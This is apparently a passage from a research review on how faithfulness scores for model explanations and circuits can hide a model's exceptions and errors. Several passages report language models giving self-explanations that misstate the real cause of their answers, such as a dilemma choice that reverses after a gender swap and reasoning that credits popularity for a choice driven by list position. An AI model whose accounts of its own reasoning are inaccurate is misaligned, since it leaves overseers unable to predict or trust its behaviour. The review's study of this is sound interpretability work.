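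Reporting coverage separately from precision keeps a narrow rule from looking like a complete description. Precision alone would not show that this rule does not apply to 85% of applicants. Koriche and colleagues note that a rule that lists every feature of a case always has a precision of 100%, though it may cover hardly anyone else.

Precision is still an average over the cases the rule covers. If the three applicants the model refused are the only self-employed people among the 150, the rule is wrong about every self-employed applicant it covers. Users of Anchors set a minimum precision. If they set it at 95%, a rule can be wrong about any exception that makes up no more than 5% of the cases it covers.

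### Linear explanations that are faithful but misleading

Other methods explain a decision with a weighted sum of a few features. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function to the outputs. Koriche and colleagues show that this function can predict the model's outputs well across all the copies and still be misleading about the copies most like the original case in the features the function uses.

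They compare two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared difference between the linear function and the model over all the copies, scaled so that confusing the two classes of a classifier counts as 1. Relevance error covers only the copies for which the linear function has the same value as it does for the original case. For a classifier, it is the share of those copies on which the model's decision differs from its decision on the original case. For a simple if-then rule, relevance error is 1 minus precision.

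The researchers trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten decisions from each, using five features per explanation. They compared LIME with two methods of their own. One of these searches, within a time limit, for the best explanation that exactly matches the model's output on the original case. LIME's fidelity error was lower than this method's on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15 and equal on the other.

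The difference was large on the Nomao dataset. LIME had a lower fidelity error than the other method (0.190 versus 0.227) but a much higher relevance error (0.405 versus 0.225). The model therefore made a different decision on about 40% of the copies that LIME's explanation did not distinguish from the original.

The main reason is that LIME's linear function does not have to match the model on the case it is explaining. It did not match exactly in any of the 160 tests. In 7 of the 80 tests on classifiers, the two differed by more than 1, on a scale where the classes are −1 and +1. A gap that large usually means the function predicts a different class from the model for that case.

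Requiring an exact match creates a link between the two errors. Let q be the share of copies for which the linear function has the same value as for the original. If that value is also the model's output on the original, the function's average error on these copies is exactly the relevance error, R. They contribute q × R to the overall fidelity error, F, and the other copies cannot make a negative contribution, so:

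R ≤ F/q

In the experiments, each copy had a 73% chance of keeping any given feature of the original, so all five features in an explanation stayed the same in at least 0.73⁵, or about 21%, of copies. The relevance error can therefore be at most 4.8 times the fidelity error, by the same arithmetic that limits how wrong a description can be about an exception of known size.

In practice, relevance error was never more than 1.95 times fidelity error for the two methods that require an exact match, so a low fidelity error was good evidence that their explanations were relevant. The guarantee does not apply to LIME, whose relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error on one dataset. Even with 100,000 copies, LIME had a higher relevance error than the researchers' own methods had with 100, on all four datasets where they varied the number of copies.

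The comparison favours the new methods because Koriche and colleagues designed them to achieve low relevance error, whereas LIME has a different goal. Results varied widely between the ten cases from each dataset. The copies may also be unrealistic, because the procedure changes each feature independently and can produce combinations no real applicant would have.

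## Do models' explanations of their own answers predict the unusual cases?

When a language model explains why it gave an answer, the explanation often reads like a rule, and the reader may expect the model to follow that rule on other questions. Researchers test this by changing the question and checking whether the explanation helps predict the new answer. In tests on models from early 2026, explanations made predictions more accurate on average, but for some explanations, every predictor who read them was wrong. A later study of unexpected behaviour found that models' explanations did not help predict it.

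### Simulation precision and generality

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a sandwich with bacon) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader who has seen a model's answer and explanation can predict its answers to related questions, called counterfactuals.

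They measure it in two ways. Simulation precision is the share of counterfactuals on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only those for which the explanation implies an answer. Simulation generality measures how varied those counterfactuals are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of counterfactuals

One of their similarity measures is the number of words that two questions share, divided by the total number of distinct words across the two questions, ignoring very common words. With "can" ignored, "Can hawks fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3.

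Suppose a model correctly says that eagles can fly, and a tester asks whether ten other birds can. Three are birds of prey, three are other birds that fly, and four are flightless, such as penguins. The model gets all ten right. The explanation "all birds can fly" implies "yes" for all ten, which matches six of the model's answers, so its precision is 60%. The explanation "birds of prey can fly" implies an answer for only three birds and matches the model's answer for each. Its precision is 100%, because precision doesn't count the seven questions for which it implies no answer.

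Precision therefore falls when a rule is too broad, but not when an explanation doesn't mention penguins. Generality is meant to reveal narrow explanations, but both of these score 2/3 on the word-overlap measure, because every pair of questions shares only the word "fly".

The test may not include penguins at all. Chen and colleagues had language models write counterfactuals to suit each explanation, so a test of the rule about birds of prey would probably ask about birds of prey. Even so, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, annotators could infer an answer for only 53% to 59% of the counterfactuals, and the others were dropped. Precision on those they could answer was between 77% and 84%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation.

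### Normalised simulatability gain

A predictor can often guess a model's answer to a similar question without any explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the explanation improves these guesses. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical, and the others cover employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers.

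For example, a model reads a short profile of an employee, predicts whether she will leave soon and explains why. The second question describes an employee with a different education and length of service. Five language models act as predictors. Each sees both questions and the model's first answer, and predicts the second answer once without the explanation and once with it. Normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

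gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 of the 27.5 percentage points that separated it from perfect accuracy, or 34.7%. Across the 18 models, that share ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models' explanations of themselves are imperfect but worth keeping. Their further evidence comes from replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, which the researchers attribute to self-knowledge. But the differences were small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply.

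### Explanations after which every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. They give the share of such explanations for ten models, and it ranges from 5.8% to 15.1%. Five of the ten are shown here:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
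| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |

The two smallest of the ten models had rates of 12.9% and 15.1%, and the other eight had rates between 5.8% and 8.8%. A higher gain did not always mean fewer highly misleading explanations. GPT-5.2 had a higher gain than Gemini 3 Flash, but it also had more explanations after which every predictor was wrong.

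The average gain can be large despite these failures because they fall on a small set of questions. With GPT-5.2's explanations, about 18% of predictions were still wrong. If the five predictors had made their mistakes independently, they would all have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the pairs. They were all wrong on 7.7%, and those pairs account for about 43% of the remaining errors.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could continue into a barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the number of deaths is equal, staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

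Other explanations leave out something that may have mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation cited mainly her occupation and did not mention race or marital status, yet it reversed the prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job. Across the income questions as a whole, however, highly misleading explanations were about as common when race or sex changed as when neither did.

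"Highly misleading" is a stronger term than the test supports. The count includes every pair on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they were also wrong before, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake. Each model also answered each question only once, so some reversals may be due to chance. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and found that inconsistent answers limited the achievable gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Since the measured gains were about 35%, inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

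### Corrected and spoiled predictions

An explanation can correct a prediction that would have been wrong or spoil one that would have been right. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call these explanations "actively helpful" and "actively harmful". The average gain subtracts one group from the other. Let B be the accuracy without explanations, c the share of wrong predictions that explanations correct, and s the share of right predictions that they spoil. Then:

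normalised gain = c − s × B/(1 − B)

For GPT-5.2, B/(1 − B) is 0.725/0.275, or 2.64. A gain of 34.7% could mean that explanations corrected 34.7% of the wrong predictions and made none of the right ones wrong, or that they corrected 47.9% of the wrong predictions and made 5% of the right ones wrong. A reader who relies on individual predictions needs to know both the share corrected and the share made wrong.

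Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, report both. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The judge received either the model's own explanation or a feature attribution, which names the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer. The results for Llama-3-8B on 1,204 pairs of questions were:

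| Explanation given to the judge | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 332 | 43 | +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 265 | 61 | +16.9 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 90 | 51 | +3.2 |
| Most influential word | 58 | 62 | −0.3 |

The number of spoiled predictions varied much less than the number of corrected ones. Step-by-step reasoning produced more than seven times the net gain of an explanation written after the answer, but it spoiled only eight fewer predictions. Naming the most influential word had almost no effect on the average, but it changed whether 120 predictions were right.

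Some of the large gains come from facts in the explanations rather than from what they show about the model's behaviour. The prompts that Hong and Roth published for the judge do not include the passage, so an explanation that repeats part of it also gives the judge facts. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2.

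Explanations may also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with about 700 questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

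### Which cases produce the gain?

Some of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured comes from pairs on which the model gave the same answer twice. Without explanations, the predictors often expected a change that did not happen. Qwen3-32B, as a predictor, made this mistake on 38.8% of the pairs with an unchanged answer, and explanations reduced that to 20.4%. Its accuracy on those pairs therefore rose by 18.4 percentage points, but its accuracy on all pairs rose by only 11.9. If u is the share of pairs with an unchanged answer and g is the improvement on the other pairs, then:

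11.9 = 18.4 × u + g × (1 − u)

If the models kept the same answer on more than about 65% of pairs, explanations made this predictor worse on the pairs where the answer changed. The same calculation gives thresholds between 63% and 89% for the other four predictors. An ordinary rule can also produce a changed answer, so not every change is an exception. But when a model departs from its stated rule, as GPT-5.2 did after the gender swap, the departure may appear as a change the predictor missed.

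Averaging over datasets can hide failures too. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gain of 33.7%, but its gain on the self-driving car dilemmas was −30.4%, which means its explanations made predictions worse. Across all 18 models, the average gain was 6.0% on those dilemmas and 42.8% on the diabetes questions.

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that the choice of counterfactuals determines what such a test measures. In six of their datasets, they paired each case with a real one that differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. It also keeps the second question close enough to the first for the explanation to be relevant. They balanced the correct answers among the paired cases, so the tests were not limited to cases with the same outcome.

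But near neighbours from real data may include few exceptions. The procedure starts only from cases with at least ten neighbours within two features, so unusual patients and employees are less likely to appear. It also cannot reveal an exception triggered by something outside the table, such as a phrase in the prompt. The researchers say their gain is an average-case measure and may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

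The results depend on how the test questions are chosen. In Hong and Roth's study with human participants, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had changed the questions. Hase and Potts kept questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by answering the question itself. Training models to write more predictive reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy on these questions by only about 2 points. Similar training raised the score by 35 points on a separate test of whether the reasoning revealed the influence of a planted hint, although that score was not plain accuracy.

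### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator read models' responses to mostly real user prompts, picked out unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

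The researchers then asked two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Five simulators, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. The explanations did not improve any simulator's predictions. Training the Qwen models on the investigator's findings helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

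Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. One study used yes-or-no decisions about structured records, and the other used odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of unusual cases, because the models and prompts also differed. The stronger simulators could predict well from the conversation alone, which left less room for an explanation to help.

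Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also omit the cause of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

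## What does scoring exceptions separately reveal, and how can it mislead?

A tester who knows which inputs are exceptions can score them separately, so the average no longer hides them. In 2026, researchers did this for circuits, which are accounts of how a language model works inside. They found that many circuits matched nearly all of a model's correct answers but few of its errors. A separate score for exceptions can also mislead, because a description that predicts exceptions everywhere can score well on it.

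### Conditional fidelity

Conditional fidelity is fidelity computed separately on exceptions and on ordinary inputs. It gives two shares, A_exception and A_ordinary, instead of combining them into the overall agreement rate A. For the description "returns the capital", it is 100% on the 183 ordinary countries and 0% on the 12 exceptions in South America.

A very different description could also score 93.8% overall. If it included the South American clause but gave the wrong capital for twelve African countries, it would also be right about 183 of 195 countries, but its conditional fidelity would be 93.4% on ordinary countries and 100% on exceptions.

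*Unifying VXAI* notes that Moradi and Samwald (2021) did something similar with classifiers. When the data were unbalanced, they calculated fidelity separately for each class, taking the classes from either the true labels or the model's own outputs. Scoring exceptions separately requires a list of them, which testers often lack. But if a task has known right answers and the model is usually right, its errors are exceptions, and the tester can list them by comparing outputs with answers.

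### What a circuit is

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers propose as an explanation for some behaviour. They test it by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still behaves like the whole network. They don't need a simulator, because they can run the circuit itself to get its predictions.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and the researchers traced most of the behaviour to 26 of them. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name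 to the output.

Wang and colleagues disabled the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences that mention three different names. They then measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit retained 87% of it. They call how closely the circuit's average matches the full model's "faithfulness". GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, so the average depends very little on the sentences it got wrong.

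### Circuits that match successes and miss errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the two groups separately. They found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences of this kind. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduces. A right answer from the circuit counts as a disagreement when the model's answer is wrong.

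They tested the 26-head manual circuit and circuits from three automated methods. With the other components replaced by averages, the results were:

| Circuit | Average faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Faithfulness here is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a circuit whose average lead equals the model's. The Edge Pruning circuits score well above 1 because they favour the right name more strongly than the model does. All three automated methods search for circuits that match the model's full output and do not reward correct answers. Yet their circuits missed most of the model's errors.

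These misses barely affect average faithfulness. Suppose that on each of the model's errors, the wrong name leads by 0.5 in the model and the right name leads by 0.5 in the circuit. The lead then differs by 1 on each error. Errors make up 0.884% of cases, so the average lead changes by 0.00884, or about 0.25% of 3.56.

The manual circuit agrees with the model about 98.8% of the time overall. The description "GPT-2 small always picks the right name" scores higher, at 99.1%, although it misses every error the model makes. Like the constant forecast of "no tornado", it gains more by avoiding false alarms than it loses by missing the exceptions.

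A circuit that outperforms its model may be useful as a replacement, but it is a poor guide to the model's weaknesses. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* (2020) makes this point about simple models fitted to complicated ones. It calls a surrogate that generalises better than the original "an actively bad result" if the aim is to understand the original, because the surrogate may hide the original's limitations.

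### When the gap shrinks or disappears

The size of the gap depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues used outputs from a single other sentence instead of averages, the manual circuit's error agreement rose from 15.2% to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2%. With constants fitted to match the model's output, error agreement was 10.0%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already found that average faithfulness is very sensitive to such choices, and recommends that researchers describe their procedure precisely.

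Some circuits reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. In a second task, a small model reads a Python function and its partly written documentation, then predicts the next argument name from 14 candidates. The model was wrong on 35% of the test prompts. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the correct answers when averages replaced the other components' outputs. When outputs from a single other prompt replaced them instead, the circuit reproduced 66.3% of both.

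A gap can also close because agreement on ordinary inputs falls. For the manual circuit on this task, the same switch from averages to single prompts cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points. Error agreement rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%, while correct agreement dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%. Reporting only the gap would have made this look like a large improvement.

Many errors are also close decisions, which a small disturbance can reverse. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. On multiple-choice science questions, this removed some of the gaps between scores on correct answers and scores on errors. One circuit for Llama 3.1 8B was unreliable on close decisions in general. It reproduced 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, compared with about 55% of the errors.

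For the sentences about Mary and John, close decisions explain much less of the gap between correct answers and errors. The manual circuit matched the model on 94.9% of the paired correct answers but 14.8% of the paired errors. Pairing reduced EAP-IG's gap from 57.4 to 39.5 points, and all the circuits for this task kept a gap under every method of disabling the rest of the model.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why a circuit matches fewer of a model's errors than its correct answers. Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the science questions used to find its circuit. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

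### Attempts to recover the errors

Zhang and colleagues gave errors more weight when searching for a circuit. When errors made up half the total weight in ACDC's objective, average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

Restoring omitted parts worked better. Starting from the manual circuit, the researchers searched for attention heads that would reproduce more errors if restored, without much loss elsewhere. The final version added 63 components, each one head at one position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences with 225 errors, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. In a further check on 5,200 sentences, the loss was somewhat larger, at 0.85 points.

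A larger circuit tends to resemble the full model more closely, so they also tried random additions with the same structure. These reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, well short of 75.1%.

The restored parts also give some clues to why the model errs. In one sentence, Courtney "gave a bone to" someone, and GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney" to "Sara". The researchers replaced the information that the restored heads take from the object's position with what they would have taken if the object were "a snack". This gave the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object therefore affects which name the model picks, even though it should be irrelevant to who receives it.

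The restored parts raised overall agreement only from 98.60% to 98.72%. Restoring them corrected 137 errors but made 106 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 31 correct answers out of 26,000. A tester comparing the two averages would have little reason to prefer the larger circuit.

### How a score on exceptions can mislead

The description "returns 'undefined' for every country" has 100% fidelity on the exceptions, which are the countries in South America. It is wrong about the other 183 countries, but a score on exceptions alone leaves those out.

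In one attempted remedy, Zhang and colleagues filled in the disabled components with values taken from sentences that the model gets wrong, and the circuits reproduced more errors. A much cruder change, which added a fixed amount to the wrong name's score in every sentence, reproduced at least as many errors while losing about as many correct answers. The remedy may therefore have worked mainly by making the circuit favour the wrong name everywhere. The comparison gives the crude change a slight advantage, because the researchers set its size using correct answers from the test.

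The same control suggests that the restored components contribute more. Zhang and colleagues applied a fixed shift to the original manual circuit, large enough to lower its correct agreement to 98.93%, matching the larger circuit's. The shifted circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Weather and economic forecasters face this problem when people judge them only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that always predicting calamity then becomes a worthwhile strategy. A forecaster who gives an honest estimate may look worse than one who exaggerates.

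They demonstrate it with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. Both parts average zero. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that. The "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster always predicts zero. Their mean squared errors were:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
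|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Much of the size of a very large outcome usually comes from the unpredictable part. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages a third of that, or 0.67. The perfect forecast is then too low by 1.33 on average, while the extremist's is too high by only 1.17.

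Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain the remedy. Forecasts for items that sold nothing on a given day will always seem too high, because no forecast of average sales is below zero. Grouping items by outcome therefore makes even an ideal forecast look biased. Grouping them by forecast avoids this problem, because items with a forecast of ten sales should sell ten on average, and any large departure is a real fault.

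The same dilemma arises with descriptions when the target's behaviour is partly random. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain kind of question 30% of the time, with no pattern anyone can find. If a description has to make a single prediction, "answers" is the best choice because it is right 70% of the time. A tester who looked only at refusals would instead choose "refuses", which is right about all of them but wrong 70% of the time overall.

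Lerch and colleagues find that the dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. The capital function is fully predictable, so the correct description scores 100% on both groups and no exaggeration can beat it. The exaggerated description "returns 'undefined' for every country" merely ties with it on the exceptions.

This problem affects current comparisons of weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the European weather centre's physics-based model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When the score covers only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally has the smallest errors. When the score also counts false alarms, an AI model called Aurora generally does best. Neither score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and the second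 can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

The physics-based model predicted 53% of the heat records that occurred, but only 35% of the records it predicted actually occurred. Aurora predicted 27% of the heat records that occurred, and 71% of the records it predicted actually occurred.

Forecasters can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by giving probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared probability forecasts of heat. Two AI systems predicted record heat better than the European centre's physics-based system, with probability errors 21% and 24% lower three days ahead. A description of a model's behaviour can also state a probability, such as "refuses about 30% of the time", which would be correct for the chatbot.

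### Exception recall and exception precision

Two figures together show whether a description predicts the right exceptions. Exception recall is the share of real exceptions that the description predicts, and exception precision is the share of predicted exceptions that are real. These are ordinary recall and precision with exceptions as the positive class. Exception precision groups inputs by what the description predicted, as Tichy recommends for forecasts, while exception recall groups them by what the target did.

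Suppose a description says that the function returns "undefined" for every country in the Americas. That covers 35 countries, including the 12 in South America, so exception recall is 12/12, or 100%, and exception precision is 12/35, or 34%. Exception precision can't be calculated for "returns the capital", because that description predicts no exceptions.

GPT-2 small's task has only two possible answers, so a circuit predicts an error whenever it picks the wrong name. The counts for the 26,000 new sentences follow from Zhang and colleagues' percentages:

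| Description | Errors predicted | Real errors among them | Exception recall | Exception precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always picks the right name" | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| Manual circuit | 202 | 32 | 14% | 16% |
| Manual circuit with a fixed shift | about 322 | 46 | 20% | 14% |
| Manual circuit with restored parts | 445 | 169 | 75% | 38% |

The fixed shift improves recall slightly and lowers precision, while the restored parts improve both. But even with the restored parts, 276 of the 445 predicted errors are sentences that the model gets right. Its correct agreement of 98.93% conceals this because correct answers are so common. If p is the share of exceptions, r is exception recall, and f is the share of ordinary inputs on which the description wrongly predicts an exception, then:

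exception precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When exceptions are rare, even a small false-positive rate f produces more false exceptions than real ones. In the reweighting experiment, recall quadrupled, but f rose from 1.3% to 9.0%. If errors had made up 0.884% of the sentences, as in the large test, exception precision would have fallen from about 6% to 3.5%.

Exception precision also depends on the share of exceptions among the test inputs. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. If the manual circuit's r and f stayed the same on such sentences, its exception precision would rise from 16% to 87%. Testers should therefore report this share along with r and f, and should not compare precision between tests where the share differs.

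When questions have more than two possible answers, testers also have to decide what counts as predicting an exception. A circuit may get the same question wrong as the model but give a different wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure, but suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer to the questions the model gets wrong.

A short clause in words can do well on both figures if the exceptions have something in common. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences like the one about Mary and John. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name, which is a stricter test than comparing two names. The model failed on 61 sentences. It failed on 42 of the 45 where the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255.

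The description "gives the right name, except when the object is 'the keys'" therefore identifies 42 of the model's 61 failures, an exception recall of 69%. Of the 45 failures it predicts, 42 occur, an exception precision of 93%. It correctly predicts whether the model succeeds in 92.7% of cases, compared with 79.7% without the exception clause. These figures are probably a little high, because the same sentences were used to write the clause and to score it. With sentences from five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%.

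Both figures also help judge descriptions written by AI. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients. They made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group. GPT-6 Astra could query each model but not see inside it. It wrote a formula for each model's predictions and listed any problems it found.

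The formulas explained 97.6% of the variance in the models' outputs on average. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, an exception recall of 96%, which is far better than that of the 2023 agents that missed almost all of FIND's altered regions. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance.

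Most of the failed reports described real departures that fell below the minimum size. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Exception precision was 40% counting only departures that reached the minimum size, and about 85% counting any real departure. A tester who reports the pair also needs to say how large a departure must be to count as an exception.

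## What do worst-slice and tail-weighted scores add?

Conditional fidelity only works if the tester knows which inputs are exceptions. Worst-slice fidelity needs only a list of groups that might differ, such as topics or groups of people. Tail-weighted scores need no list, because they focus on whichever inputs produce the largest errors. Such scores have revealed failures that averages missed, including explanations that were 21 percentage points less faithful for one racial group than on average. But they vary more by chance than an average does, and a tail-weighted score adds nothing when every prediction is scored only as right or wrong.

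### The lowest score on a list

To measure worst-slice fidelity, the tester divides the inputs into a stated list of slices, scores the description's fidelity on each one and reports the lowest score. If the slices are continents, the description "returns the capital" scores 100% on five of them and 0% on South America, so its worst-slice fidelity is 0%.

The worst-slice score depends on how the tester groups the countries. If the tester groups them by first letter instead, the South American countries end up in different slices. The lowest score is then 75%, for the slice made up of Vanuatu, Vatican City, Venezuela and Vietnam.

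Worst-slice scores come from research on training classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to reduce errors on the group with the worst results instead of the average error, and worst-group accuracy became a common measure of success. Worst-slice fidelity replaces accuracy with agreement between a description and its target. Zhang and colleagues in effect used two slices when they scored circuits separately on a model's correct answers and its errors.

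### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues define two measures of how unevenly an explanation serves different groups:

maximum gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

mean gap between groups = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

For "returns the capital", the maximum gap is 93.8 percentage points. Five of the 15 possible pairs of continents include South America and differ by 100 points, so the mean gap across all pairs is 33.3 points.

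The researchers trained neural networks and simpler logistic regression models on four datasets, without telling them anyone's sex or race. They then explained the models with LIME, SHAP (which calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction), small decision trees, and sums of curves known as generalized additive models. These are some of the gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points:

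| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME, maximum gap | LIME, mean gap | Tree, maximum gap | Tree, mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 (sex) | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 (race) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The maximum gap can look small when the worst-served group is large, because that group pulls the average down towards its own score. With two groups, if w is the worst-served group's share of the inputs:

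maximum gap = (1 − w) × gap between the groups

For LIME on the income data, 6.9/20.6 is about a third, so the group with the lowest fidelity must make up about two thirds of the people. A tester who checked only smaller groups for low fidelity would have missed this. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, model and global explanation (a tree or additive model), the largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven cases and the smallest group in six.

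Gaps were usually smaller for logistic regression, which is easier to imitate with a linear explanation. SHAP had no gaps when it used all of a model's features, because it then reproduces each prediction exactly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

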